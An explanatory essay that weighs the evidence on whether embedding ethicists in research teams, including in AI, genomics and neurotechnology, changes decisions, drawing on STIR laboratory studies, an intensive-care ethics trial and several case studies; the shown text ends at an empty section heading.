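# Does embedded ethics change research and product decisions? The evidence

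## What embedded ethics is and how its effect could be shown

Embedded ethics is the practice of having an ethicist, philosopher or social scientist work regularly inside a technical team during research or development. This person attends meetings, learns enough about the technology to follow the team's decisions, and raises ethical questions while those decisions are still open. Research groups have tried this in genomics, nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neurotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). The purpose is to change what teams build and release, but it is hard to show that embedded ethics does so.

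The definition of embedded ethics centers on regular contact between an ethicist and the team. *Embedded ethics*, a proposal for medical AI by McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), describes an ethicist who belongs to the team as the best arrangement. If money is short, the proposal allows for an ethicist based elsewhere who regularly joins the team's meetings. It rules out arrangements in which the team calls an ethicist only when it senses trouble, because the team may overlook problems.

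Embedded ethics differs from review by an ethics board, which judges a study plan and can refuse to approve it. Boards often review a technology late. McLennan and colleagues point out that medical AI may not reach an ethics committee until clinical trials begin, after developers have finished much of the design. An embedded researcher joins earlier and stays longer, but usually has no veto. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) reports that technical colleagues often wanted the embedded researcher to do the board's job of judging their research ethics.

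Written principles, such as fairness or transparency, leave developers to work out what the words require of a particular system, and most developers have no training in doing so. Ethics teaching tries to supply that training, and it is also called embedded ethics. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), for example, uses that heading for a Harvard programme in which students analyse bias and privacy as part of their coding assignments. Such teaching prepares people for decisions they may face later, whereas embedding, as the term is used here, means having another person present when the decisions come up.

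### From genomics to AI teams

Embedded ethics grew out of ELSI research, the study of ethical, legal and social implications that funders have supported alongside science since the Human Genome Project. ELSI scholars typically ran their own projects in parallel with the scientists' work. *Mapping the Integrative Field* (Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2015) traces a shift in policy away from that arrangement. A 2003 US law on nanotechnology called for research on societal and ethical concerns to be part of the technical work, and European funders moved in the same direction. Social scientists and humanities scholars went into laboratories, some through Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a programme in which an embedded researcher questions scientists about their decisions.

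A group centred on the Technical University of Munich then applied the idea to AI. McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2020) argued for it in a three-page journal comment, *An embedded ethics approach for AI development*, and the 2022 paper developed it for medicine. That paper lists three merits: embedding would help developers deal with problems specific to medical AI, such as outputs that neither doctors nor developers can explain; turn general principles into guidance for a given project; and help fill gaps in regulation.

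McLennan and colleagues argue for these merits but report no outcomes. They write that they "believe" in the approach and are "optimistic" about it. Their example of success is the ethicist Jeantine Lunshof, who joined a bioengineering institute at Harvard. She attended laboratory meetings, co-wrote papers and helped to draft protocols, but none of these activities is itself a changed decision. Willem and colleagues had more experience to draw on, from seven health projects since 2019, and they recommend nine methods that have "proven successful". They base that judgment on their own use of the methods, and they do not compare any of the seven projects with a similar one that had no embedded researcher.

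The Munich group's 2020 comment raised the question of how to judge whether embedded ethicists have done a good job, as Bleher and Braun (2023) note in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*. They criticize the approach for delivering ethical theory through a person without setting criteria for that person's judgments, so that two ethicists could give opposite advice in similar cases. A study of one embedded ethicist therefore tests the individual as much as the practice, and its result may not carry over to the next ethicist appointed.

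### Five levels of effect

Embedded ethics can have an effect at five levels: awareness, deliberation, change in practice, lasting change, and effect on the people the technology affects. In an invented case, a university team has recorded 5,000 people with a speech disorder and plans to remove the names and put the recordings online for anyone who builds speech recognition software. An embedded ethicist asks whether listeners could still recognise the speakers, and whether the speakers agreed to commercial use.

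| Level | In the example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The engineers realise that a voice can identify a speaker even without a name | Their accounts of the risks, before and after |
| Deliberation | The team compares open download, access on application, and no release | Minutes or a recording of the meeting |
| Change in practice | The team gives up open download and lets researchers apply for access | The earlier release plan, set beside the actual terms |
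| Lasting change | A year after the ethicist has left, the team makes the same check on its next dataset | Later releases that nobody prompted the team to check |
| Effect on people | Fewer speakers suffer identification or the cloning of their voices | Rates of harm, compared with those under open download |

Each step can fail. The engineers may see the risk but say nothing because a conference deadline is two days away. The team may discuss the risk carefully and still choose open download, as planned. It may restrict this release but return to its old habits once the ethicist's contract ends. The restriction may last for years without protecting anyone because copies of the recordings already circulate. It could even hurt the speakers by slowing work on software that would recognize their speech.

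Real studies have the same gaps. In *Research integrity in practice*, Evans and van der Steen (2026) evaluated a research integrity programme in a Dutch team that studies dementia and the end of life. The programme had no embedded ethicist, but it brought regular discussion of dilemmas into a working group. Nine junior researchers wrote essays about it. In the eight essays that Evans and van der Steen analysed, the writers most often praised learning to see the grey areas in research. This is evidence of awareness, and Evans and van der Steen leave the question of which kinds of training affect how people conduct research to future studies.

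The gap between deliberation and decision appears in health technology assessments, which advise health systems on whether to adopt a test or treatment. *Inclusion and use of ethical analysis in health technology assessment reports* reviewed 190 reports relevant to genetic screening of newborns and found that ethical considerations were part of the stated rationale in only 24 (13 percent). In five reports, the recommendation merely reminded the decision-maker to consider ethical factors if approving the application. Ethics may have had some influence that the reports did not record, but thelack of a record means that an ethics chapter alone does not show that ethics changed the recommendation.

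### The attribution problem

Suppose the team planned on Monday to offer open download, the ethicist spoke on Wednesday, and on Friday the team chose access on application instead. The documents prove that the plan changed. Attributing the change to the embedding requires showing that it would not have happened otherwise. That depends on what the team would have decided with no ethicist in the room, which nobody observed.

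The nearest substitute is a comparison team with similar recordings and no ethicist. Most accounts of embedding don't include one, and technical projects often differ so much that a fair match is hard to find. A dated plan from before the ethicist spoke helps because it shows that something changed, but it doesn't show why.

Self-selection can also make a comparison misleading. A laboratory head who invites an ethicist in may already worry about privacy. That laboratory would probably release data more cautiously than its neighbours even without the ethicist, so anyone who simply compared them would mistake the head's caution for the ethicist's effect. Embedded researchers also introduce selection when they choose which teams to join and which episodes to write up.

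The embedded researcher is often the one who judges whether the work had an effect. That person knows the team best but also has the most reason to hope that a year's work made a difference. Willem and colleagues assess methods that they themselves applied. The same problem arises in companies. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of 70 ethics workshops, was written by people who worked at Google or Google DeepMind. Van der Steen, who led the Dutch programme, brought in Evans as an outside analyst, expressly to offset a personal conviction that the programme was worthwhile. This precaution takes little effort and guards against bias in how the essays are read, but not in what the participants chose to put in them.

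Participants may give the answers they think will be welcome. The junior researchers in the Dutch study were writing for the head of their own programme, who had asked whether it was "of any benefit". One of the nine withdrew an essay when an outsider was due to read it. Willem and colleagues acknowledge that people interviewed by a colleague can leave out what they would rather not tell someone they work with. Satisfaction is also a poor guide for another reason. In *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014) explain that a doctor in a hospital may be pleased with an ethicist merely because the ethicist agreed, and a family may resent excellent advice that led to a decision they did not want.

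Some changes would have happened without the ethicist. Between Monday and Friday, the team's funder might have published new rules on voice data, or the website that hosts the recordings might have stopped accepting open uploads. The longer an ethicist stays, the more of these outside events happen, so the results of long embeddings are the hardest to interpret, even though long embeddings have the best chance of producing lasting change.

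All these problems tend to make embedding look more effective than it is. Prevented harm can make it look less effective, because it leaves no record. If requiring people to apply for access keeps the recordings from a fraudster, no one sees the fraud that would have happened. An ethicist's presence may even stop a careless plan before anyone proposes it, so there is no Monday document to compare with Friday's. A study could therefore overstate the effect or miss it, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

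### The reply from capacity and relationships

Supporters say that embedding builds a team's capacity to reflect and the relationships through which people can raise ethical questions, and that counting changed decisions misses both. Fisher and colleagues quote one definition of integration that makes "long-term reflective capacity building" its aim. Research on a related role gives this view some support. English local authorities have hosted embedded public health researchers, whose job is to bring evidence into policy. Interviews in *Embedding Researchers into Local Government Public Health Teams* suggest that objective measures miss gradual shifts, such as new conversations between organisations, and that counts of meetings or presentations mean little without context.

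Embedding can still be tested, though the complaint about crude measures is fair. A team with greater capacity should behave differently at some point, and evaluators can look for this at the fourth level, after the embedded researcher has left. They could give a new dataset with a hidden problem to that team and to one that never had an ethicist, then ask outsiders to compare how the two handle it. If they handle it alike, saying that embedding increased the team's capacity means little.

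Relationships are harder to accept as an end in themselves. *The role of embedded public health researchers in local government* (Dowling, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful attempt to measure them. It proposes early markers, such as whether staff trust and value the researcher's expertise, and later ones, such as whether staff seek evidence. The five researchers behind the scheme derived it from their own memos and from interviews with one another, and one of them found it hard to say "what is my contribution there?" They present the scheme as something for others to test, and the link from trust to changed decisions has yet to be shown.

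Trust can also have drawbacks. The ethicists in 4D PICTURE, a project that develops decision tools for cancer care, favour embedding. But they warn in *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* that an ethicist so close to the work may leave fundamental questions undiscussed, such as the growing influence of large technology companies on health care. An ethicist could therefore get on well with a team but no longer ask whether the project should exist.

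Supporters of this kind of work, as well as outsiders, insist that it change practice. Fisher and colleagues, a sympathetic group that includes STIR's founder, write that successful integration "demonstrably changes technical practice". They report that some critics find few or no relevant outcomes, and concede that even proven outcomes might not be worth the time they take. They ask future researchers to evaluate whether the interventions work.

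### A randomised test in intensive care

The effect of ethics advice can be tested in a randomised trial. In 2003 Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published such a trial of ethics consultation in the intensive care units of seven US hospitals. The consultant entered a case once a conflict had arisen or was imminent, so the trial provides no direct evidence about embedding.

Nurses looked for adult patients whose care had led, or was about to lead, to a conflict over values, for instance between a family and doctors who thought further treatment futile. The trial enrolled 551 of them. A computer assigned 278 at random to the offer of an ethics consultation and 273 to usual care. Chance, and not the doctors' interest in ethics, decided who got the offer, which deals with self-selection and supplies the comparison group at a stroke. The physician Uday Nanavaty gives the results in Relias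 Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*. Among patients who died before leaving hospital, the averages were:

| Outcome | Consultation offered | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Days in hospital | 8.66 | 11.62 |
| Days in intensive care | 6.42 | 7.86 |
| Days on a ventilator | 6.52 | 8.22 |
| Days of artificial nutrition and hydration | 7.36 | 8.38 |

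The first three differences were statistically significant and the fourth was not.

Only 211 of the 278 patients randomly assigned to a consultation received one. So did 77 of the 273 assigned to usual care, because staff could still request one. The investigators analysed all patients in their original groups, which preserves the benefit of randomisation. Nanavaty thinks the crossover makes it hard to attribute the result to the consultations. But crossover usually makes two groups more alike, so it is more likely to shrink a real difference than to create a false one.

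Nanavaty's worry about deaths is more serious. There were 173 deaths in the consultation group and 156 in usual care. The difference could be chance, but the trial was perhaps too small to rule out a real effect. The main results also cover only patients who died. Randomisation made the whole groups comparable, but not necessarily the dying patients within them, and if consultation led to the death of some who might have lived, shorter stays would not be a benefit. Later evidence is reassuring. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, a review of earlier reviews, reports a pooled reduction in intensive care stays of 1.21 days (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 2.25) and no effect on mortality.

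A smaller trial in Taiwan measured an outcome that is harder to assess than a number of days. Chen and colleagues randomised 62 patients and asked whether those involved had reached a consensus on the goal of care. They had in 28 of the 33 cases where consultation was offered and in 7 of the 29 where it was not. The difference is large, but the trial defined consensus differently for each group. In the consultation group, it meant that someone had followed one of the ethicist's suggested options; in the other group, the family and staff had to agree. The staff who reported whether there was consensus also knew which patients had seen an ethicist.

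Hospitals record days in intensive care whether or not anyone is studying ethics. The unit is the same for every patient, and the results are available within weeks, but people dispute what they mean. Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical ethics consultations*, reviewed 48 studies and found widely varying outcomes and few validated measures. They note that some in the field object to using "non-beneficial" treatment as a measure, since patients and families may value what clinicians consider pointless.

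Design decisions are harder to test this way. Restricting access to voice recordings and delaying a product launch can't be measured in a common unit, and reasonable people will disagree about whether either was an improvement. A trial also couldn't easily assign an ethicist to some of a team's decisions and not others, because engineers will apply what they learn from one decision to the next, as advocates of capacity-building hope. It would have to randomise whole teams, so seven laboratories with one team each would provide only seven cases, whereas Schneiderman and colleagues had 551 patients from seven hospitals.

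## Laboratory studies that recorded changes in practice

The laboratory programme STIR produced 30 studies that followed roughly the same plan, though it did not assign its teams at random. The embedded researchers noted what scientists did as well as what they said, and recorded a change in practice in about two thirds of the studies.

### How a STIR study works

Erik Fisher, who leads the programme, developed the method during a 33-month laboratory study and then shortened it to 12 weeks so that others could repeat it. An embedded researcher interviews the participating scientists at the start and end, meets each of them about once a week, and spends much of the remaining time watching them work. In *What happens in the Lab*, Schuurbiers (2011) describes spending 8 to 12 hours a week in a biotechnology department in Delft and then in a life sciences school in Arizona. He followed two doctoral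 students closely in each place, went to their laboratory meetings when he could, and drew charts of their decisions, which the students corrected.

Each session centres on a decision that the scientist has to make soon. The two of them work through the decision protocol, a four-part grid, and return to earlier parts as new points come up. A dispute over laboratory waste shows how the parts fit together. Bastien Miorin, a master's student in political science, had joined a US environmental engineering laboratory where a researcher was throwing nanomaterials (materials with extremely small engineered structures) into the municipal waste. Fisher and Guston (2012) tell the case as a story in *STIR*, an annual report on the project. The table sorts its facts under the protocol's headings.

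| Part of the protocol | What it covers | The waste case |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | A decision coming up | How to dispose of used nanomaterials |
| Considerations | Whatever bears on the decision | Keeping the research moving; possible public concern, which the researcher dismissed; whether the material is hazardous |
| Alternatives | The different things the scientist could do | Carry on using municipal waste, or treat the material as hazardous waste |
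| Outcomes | The likely choice and its consequences | The researcher stopped using municipal waste and called a laboratory meeting, which could not settle whether the material was hazardous |

The grid should work by widening its two middle parts. Once a scientist thinks about people outside the laboratory, the municipal bin is no longer the only option, and what was routine becomes a decision. The embedded researcher is not supposed to recommend an answer, and the scientists remain free to change nothing. Schuurbiers was less neutral and openly tried to widen what the students considered, with questions such as "Would the cells survive if you throw them into the lake?"

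STIR researchers then classify what happened using a framework called midstream modulation. "Midstream" refers to research and development, which come after funders set priorities and before regulators step in. A modulation is a gradual shift in the course of the work. *From Affect to Action* (Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein, 2020) defines three kinds. In de facto modulation, social and ethical considerations affect the work without anyone reflecting on them. It becomes reflexive when the scientist notices this, and deliberate when the scientist changes a practice in response. The waste case can be read as all three in turn: the disposal habit rested on an unexamined assumption about risk, a conversation exposed the assumption, and the habit ended.

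Reflexive modulation corresponds to awareness, and deliberate modulation corresponds to change in practice. Awareness often began when scientists admitted that they made decisions at all. The director of a genetics laboratory told the embedded researcher Shannon Conley, "We don't really make decisions around here." One participant in the same study later ended a session with the protocol by saying, "I guess this really is a decision!"

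### Thirty studies in 13 countries

Fisher summarised the results in a project report to the US National Science Foundation, which funded the programme. The laboratories worked on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other emerging fields. The scientists came to think about their work in new ways in 93 percent of the studies, deliberated more about values in 83 percent, and made practical adjustments to procedures or research directions in 66 percent.

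These figures are numbers of studies, so a laboratory that changed one procedure in 12 weeks counts as much as one that changed ten. Decisions may not have changed often within a study. Fisher and Guston write that wider considerations and new alternatives "occasionally" combined to change a decision.

The embedded researchers could use the protocol as they liked, and some preferred other methods. They used it to structure their conversations frequently in 11 studies, infrequently in 11, and never in 8. Fisher gives the results for these groups as percentages, so the counts below are inferred from those percentages and the group sizes.

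| Use of the protocol | Studies | Recorded deliberation about society | Recorded adjustments to practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | No separate figure | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | No separate figure | 9 |
| Frequent or infrequent | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| None | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| All studies | 30 | 25 | 20 |

The inferred counts fit the overall results, since 25 is 83 percent of 30 and 20 is two thirds of it.

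Of the 22 studies that used the protocol, 20 recorded an adjustment, and none of the other 8 did. If the protocol had no connection with the result, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 8 in a million by Fisher's exact test. There are 30,045,015 ways to choose which 20 of the 30 studies record an adjustment, and all 20 fall among the 22 that used the protocol in only 231 of them. For deliberation, where the counts are 21 of 22 and 4 of 8, the probability is about 1 in 90.

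The test treats the studies as independent, but many were not. Ten doctoral students formed the core of the project, and the plan was for each to study two laboratories. A student who was quick to notice changes would probably find them in both. In a bad case, the 30 studies would form 15 pairs with identical results within each pair. The comparison would then be 10 of 11 against 0 of 4, and the probability would rise to about 1 in 270, which would still make chance a poor explanation.

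All 11 studies with frequent use recorded adjustments, as did 9 of the 11 with infrequent use. Fisher finds the first result most striking, but a gap at least this large in favour of frequent use would arise by chance about 24 percent of the time. The figures are therefore weak evidence that frequent use works better than infrequent use.

Even if the result wasn't due to chance, other differences between the groups could explain it, partly because the embedded researchers chose whether to use the protocol. A friendly laboratory with time to spare makes regular sessions easy and may also be more willing to change. Where scientists kept cancelling, an embedded researcher might have given up on the protocol and, for the same reason, seen no changes. Someone who had come mainly to observe would have had little use for the grid and little wish to change anything.

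The protocol also makes changes easier to detect, because it produces regular notes of the decision, the options and the likely outcome. Without those notes, an embedded researcher could see a departure from the plan and not recognise it. But doctoral students adjust their experiments all the time, so anyone who asks about their decisions for 12 weeks will hear of adjustments that would have happened anyway. On this point, Fisher says only that the adjustments "correlated to the interactions".

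All 30 laboratories had an embedded researcher, so the comparison does not test embedding against its absence. Taken at face value, it suggests that a researcher's presence alone is not enough to change practice. In eight studies a researcher joined the laboratory without using the protocol to structure conversations, and none of the eight recorded a change in practice. Schuurbiers did include a small comparison. He interviewed four more students, one from each of the same research groups, at the start and end but did not follow their work. The interviews can show whether the students he followed came to talk differently from the others, but they are weak evidence of what anyone did at the bench. Because both sets of students belonged to the same groups, his influence could also have spread to the students he did not follow.

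The project could have run a stronger test, because each core student was to study two comparable laboratories. Choosing at random which of the two used the protocol would have separated the protocol's effect from the student's own skill and enthusiasm. If all ten students had then recorded changes only in the laboratory with the protocol, the probability of that result by chance would have been about 1 in 1,000. An outsider could have looked for changes in both laboratories by reading their dated notebooks.

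Smolka and Fisher (2024), in *Testing Reflexive Practitioner Dialogues*, have since tried the grid without an embedded researcher. After an introductory workshop, pairs of people involved in meditation research took each other through it in dialogues of about 20 minutes. The pilot results indicate that these dialogues can make people more aware of conflicts between values and help them redirect decisions. If larger studies find the same, some of the effect attributed to the embedded researcher in STIR may come from the questions alone. Repetition may still matter, since Smolka and Fisher also note that regular, time-intensive engagement has changed research practice more than one-off workshops have.

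### What counted as a change

The examples in the annual reports vary considerably in how much they concern ethics. Schuurbiers once gave a presentation to a laboratory group in which he asked critical questions about its ethical and safety practices. A heated debate followed, and several people started wearing lab coats again. One of them told him that they had already thought about doing so, even though it would raise eyebrows, and that the presentation had brought back old habits of taking care. This is fairly good evidence that the presentation prompted the change, because a participant said it did. It is weaker evidence for the protocol, because the change followed a talk rather than use of the protocol.

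Paul Ellwood, a doctoral student in management, worked with a researcher who was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. Tests of the wet cycle had found none that did. The researcher switched to the dry cycle, which gave much more revealing results. Ellwood notes that the switch had come up in an earlier session with the protocol. In Conley's study, a genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients after she had used the protocol with one researcher and led a group discussion on responsible innovation. Fisher's project report also describes gains in efficiency. One laboratory found a new approach to a failed experiment, and another cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process.

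A change can reasonably be called ethical if the scientists made it out of concern for someone's welfare or rights, and not simply to get better results. The waste case meets this test most clearly, because the people at risk were outside the laboratory and the researcher gave up time to deal with the question. The newsletter probably meets it, although a laboratory also benefits from patients' goodwill. The lab coat decision narrowly meets it, since the researcher who explained it mentioned personal safety and clean clothes. The dishwasher tests do not meet it on the evidence given. Particles left on plates might affect people's health, but Fisher and Guston do not say that this was why the researcher switched.

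Fisher welcomes the technical gains because they suggest that creativity and responsiveness to society can reinforce each other. These gains might well persuade a laboratory head to accept an embedded researcher. But the project report does not separate technical adjustments from ethical ones, so the 66 percent is an upper limit on the share of studies that recorded an ethical change in practice.

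The most far-reaching question in the annual reports led to no recorded change. Federica Lucivero, a philosopher, told a US laboratory that it was justifying its long-term research with two contradictory visions. The director accepted that there might be a tension and suggested that it might soon be time to reconsider the agenda, which amounts to deliberation at most.

Even in the waste case, two accounts differ on the order of events. In the 2012 account, the researcher dismisses the discussion as "a waste of time" and soon afterwards stops using municipal waste. In *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2011), the remark comes with or after the change, and the complaint is that the discussion had slowed the research without a clear benefit. Both accounts include the same change in practice, and in both the researcher later joins Miorin in arguing that such discussions can reveal problems for policymakers.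 But the order matters for judging whether Miorin had persuaded the researcher when the practice changed.

There is little evidence that such changes last. A year and a half after Schuurbiers finished his second study, the director of that laboratory observed that some changes had "stuck" and others had not, and thought that changes lasted only when they related to the student's own research motivations. If that is generally true, the changes most likely to fade are those that protect other people but hinder the research, which is where embedded ethics is most needed. But this is one person's impression, and Fisher and Guston do not say which changes lasted. Commercial motives could have a similar effect in companies, but Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) pointed out that few people had examined whether the method suits industry.

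### COVID-19 researchers in Germany

A recent study shows how loosely the label "deliberate" can be applied. In *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026) recruited five early-career scientists from a large German project on the airborne spread of the virus. One left after five weeks for lack of time, and the analysis covers the other four. All five had their first session in person, but three then continued online, where the embedded researcher could observe little beyond the conversation.

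The clearest results concern awareness. When first asked who had a stake in the research, one participating scientist named project partners and companies. Asked again twelve weeks later, the scientist added people in public spaces, who might be safer because of the research. The interviews cannot show whether the scientist's outlook had changed or the scientist had learned what kind of answer the interviewer was interested in.

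Yaddanapudi and colleagues follow another participant's views on talking to the public. In week 1, the scientist thought it would take time away from the laboratory. In week 2, the scientist said it could help people trust the results. By week 12, members of the public had responded warmly to the work, and the scientist felt encouraged and promised to "absolutely join" the institute's open science day. Yaddanapudi and colleagues class this promise as deliberate modulation, which they define as an observable shift in practice, but the scientist had only stated an intention to attend. The public's warm response, rather than the protocol, may also have prompted the promise.

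Two other participants came closer to changing what they did. One started to redistribute project money within a research group after reflecting on who was responsible for managing it. The other looked for ways to make a product cheaper after recognising that cost affects who can use it. The second case has a clear ethical motive, but the first could be good management. Yaddanapudi and colleagues describe each case in only a sentence or two and give no earlier budget or design for comparison.

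They acknowledge that the effort can put people off, as it did the participant who left, and that 12 weeks is too short to reveal lasting effects. They also acknowledge that the embedded researcher may steer the questions towards topics that look likely to produce reflection, which weakens their claim that the protocol itself keeps the embedded researcher's values and suggestions out of the sessions. They find it hard to separate the effect of the sessions from ordinary professional development. Scientists at the start of their careers learn quickly anyway, and the study had no comparison group.

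## Ethicists inside long-running research projects

STIR studies usually end after 12 weeks. An ethicist who stays for years can learn who really makes a project's decisions and can give advice before a plan is carried out. The advice changes the plan only if someone with the authority and money to act on it does so in time. The evidence on these longer stays comes from individual cases, and most of the favourable accounts come from embedded researchers or their host institutions.

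### From interviews to a design change

In a project at the Technical University of Munich, ethicists followed their advice through to the developers' decisions. Engineers there are developing PhysioMio, a wearable device that senses muscle activity so that people recovering from a stroke can train at home. Bechtel, Buyx and Zimmermann (2026), in *Implications for Care Relationships in Technology-Supported Stroke Rehabilitation*, describe working alongside the engineers as embedded ethicists. Bechtel, a medical student writing a doctoral thesis, interviewed 13 patients and seven physical therapists between October 2023 and January 2026. There was no working device to try, so she showed them pictures of an early sensor and described the rest. Her team took the findings to regular meetings with the developers and, near the end of the study, interviewed the developers about what they had done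 with the findings.

The developers reported two changes to the design. They had planned to show patients how their progress compared with other patients'. Some patients liked the idea, but others thought it unfair because people start from different points and recover at different rates. The developers decided to compare each patient only with their own starting point. They had also imagined people wearing the device all day, which they described to the ethicists as a developer's point of view, in which "all data is relevant". Patients wanted therapists to see only what was relevant, so the developers decided to summarise each day's data and keep detailed recording for training exercises.

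This is a change in practice, and the evidence for what caused it is stronger than in most cases, because there was an earlier plan and the developers say the interviews led them to revise it. But the ethicists who gave the advice also collected the evidence that the developers had followed it. The developers were also responding to what future users wanted, and a good user researcher with no training in ethics might have brought back the same answers. In that case, the change should be credited to asking patients early. The effect on patients is unknown, and those who found comparison reassuring will not have it. Bechtel and colleagues also recommend letting patients choose what data to share and change their minds during treatment, but they do not report that the developers agreed.

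PhysioMio is a sensor device, and AI was only one topic in the interviews. An equally specific design change in a medical AI system is hard to find. In 4D PICTURE, the cancer project, the embedded ethicists and the other researchers listed 13 ethical challenges. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* reports that this work prompted research questions about whether to include certain demographic variables in the project's predictive models. Those questions are evidence of deliberation, and would count as a change in practice only if they led to a model with different variables.

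*Every neuroscience lab needs an ethicist*, an article in The Transmitter by an embedded ethicist, describes another concrete change. A neuropathologist and a neurobiologist had asked the ethicist how best to recruit brain donors among people in end-of-life care. Their short conversation led to ethics work in three projects of the BRAIN Initiative, a large US brain research programme. The ethicist and the scientists revised the recruitment materials and changed how they selected donors, to guard against recruiter bias. The motive was plainly ethical, since dying people are easy to pressure. However, the article argues for hiring ethicists, and it does not describe the old materials or how recruiters had been biased.

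Both cases had favourable conditions. The people who received the advice could act on it themselves, the changes probably took little time or money, and nobody had to give up the project's main aim. The scientists recruiting donors had even asked for help.

### Ten years at a neurotechnology centre

The Center for Neurotechnology, based at the University of Washington, has had philosophers working with its engineers since the US National Science Foundation funded it in 2011. One of them, Timothy Brown, had a desk in its BioRobotics Lab for four years. According to *Between humanity and technology*, a University of Washington article that also invites donations, the head of the lab had specifically asked for an ethicist. Brown says in the article that the desk mattered because engineers could drop by with questions as they came up.

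The laboratory was working on deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver current to treat conditions such as tremor. Most stimulators run constantly and can disturb speech and balance. The engineers were testing one that switched on only when it sensed a tremor coming. Brown helped with the tests and asked participants whether the implant had affected their moods or made their actions feel like someone else's. The embedding therefore changed the research, because experiments on the device now included asking patients for their views of it, but it is less clear that it changed the device itself.

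In *When Neuroethicists Become Labmates* (2017), Brown and Thompson discuss what success meant to them. Brown points to the skills and ideas they developed as researchers. Margaret Thompson, an electrical engineer in the same laboratory, says she became better at explaining why neural technology is worth pursuing and learned to consider improvements that an able-bodied engineer might overlook. She adds that grant reviewers cite the collaboration as a strength. That gives a laboratory a reason to keep an ethicist whether or not the ethicist changes anything. The collaboration also had drawbacks for Thompson, who had to take time from her own doctoral research and worried that colleagues would find the work "touchy-feely".

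In *From an ethics 'side dish' to 'your modus operandi'*, Tubig, Brown and colleagues (2024) interviewed researchers about the centre's ten years of ethics work. The scientists described a culture in which people had come to expect ethics throughout research and design. They found it useful to have several ways of working with ethicists, and they felt more able to deal with ethical questions themselves. Keeping this ability after moving to laboratories without an ethicist would be a lasting change, the fourth level of effect, but interviews can show only that the scientists believed they had acquired it. The interviewing team included Brown and the two leaders of the centre's ethics programme, Sara Goering and Eran Klein, so the scientists were assessing the programme for the people who had run it.

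The scientists also talked about how hard it is to measure such an effect. In a lecture at Georgetown University, reported in The Hoya's *Center for Neuroengineering Hosts Seminar on Ethics Integration in Neuroscience Research*, Goering said that joint publications are a common sign of a successful collaboration but appear long after an experiment has ended. Many of the scientists had told her team that they rethought what was important in their work, which counts as awareness and perhaps deliberation. The ethicist writing in The Transmitter likewise finds that joint papers and lectures do not capture the change in a laboratory's culture, and notes that many projects use stories to describe the effect of embedding instead. Stories can show how advice led to a decision, but not how often this happens.

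Brown disagrees with those who advise ethicists to keep a critical distance from scientists. He argues that laboratories use ethicists as rubber stamps when the relationship is distant and one-sided, whereas good colleagues take each other's work seriously. That may be true of ethicists and scientists who work side by side, but in genomics the main limits on ethicists' influence came from above the laboratory level.

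### Genomics and the funder's questions

Jeantine Lunshof began working in geneticist George Church's Harvard laboratory in 2006, according to the Wyss Institute's *A model of collaborative ethics to guide translational research*. The institute, which develops engineering inspired by biology, now employs her to lead what she calls collaborative ethics. In an interview for *Humans of the Wyss*, she says the ethicist works as a colleague and studies the scientific work, not the scientists.

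Beyond her help with protocols and papers, Lunshof's most concrete contribution concerns consent. The Wyss Institute's *Jeantine Lunshof* credits her with developing Open Consent for the Personal Genome Project, in which volunteers allow researchers to publish their genomes and health information. The volunteers are not promised anonymity, because a genome can identify its owner. The new consent procedure changed practice for the people the research affects. Her role in that change is less certain, since the credit comes from her employer.

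A common criticism of ELSI research is that it has generally supported genomics and seldom redirected it. Open consent also illustrates this criticism. It gave volunteers a more honest account of the risk, which helped the project go ahead with publishing their genomes.

*A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024) uses documents, news coverage and interviews to trace this pattern to decisions by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). James Watson, the first head of the Human Genome Project, promised in 1988 to spend up to 3 percent of its funds on ethics. The ELSI working group that followed was supposed to develop policy options as well as support research. After Francis Collins took over in 1993, he and his staff limited the group's budget and how often it met. They vetoed its plan for a book on the implications of behavioural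 genetics and delayed its statement criticising *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that claimed there were racial differences in IQ scores. The group's chair, Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996, and a reorganisation left the programme with much less power to recommend policy.

Embedding came next, and the people Karabin and colleagues interviewed traced it to a $30 million study of screening for hereditary haemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron. The study ran from 2000 to 2006 and included ELSI researchers from the start, but the NIH had already fixed much of their work. In its 1998 call for proposals, it specified their questions, required surveys, and set the periods in which they could do the research. They could ask people how they had experienced screening but did not hear from those who might have refused it. They also had no effective way to challenge whether the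 study should go ahead.

Even so, the outcome only partly fits the criticism. The findings led to recommendations against screening the general population, for reasons that included cost, insurance and psychological effects as well as doubts about the medical benefits. The embedded ELSI research contributed to this decision not to use a genetic test widely, though the medical doubts might have been enough on their own. The ELSI researchers' surveys also found that most people accepted genetic screening and had not experienced discrimination, and the study's scientists took this as support for bringing genomics into the clinic.

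Karabin and colleagues are ELSI scholars and critics who want a different programme, one that gives embedded researchers more freedom to pursue justice. That preference affects their account, but the terms of the 1998 call do not depend on it. The ELSI researchers could influence the answer to the question the NIH had chosen, but had little say in choosing it.

### Too many laboratories for one ethicist

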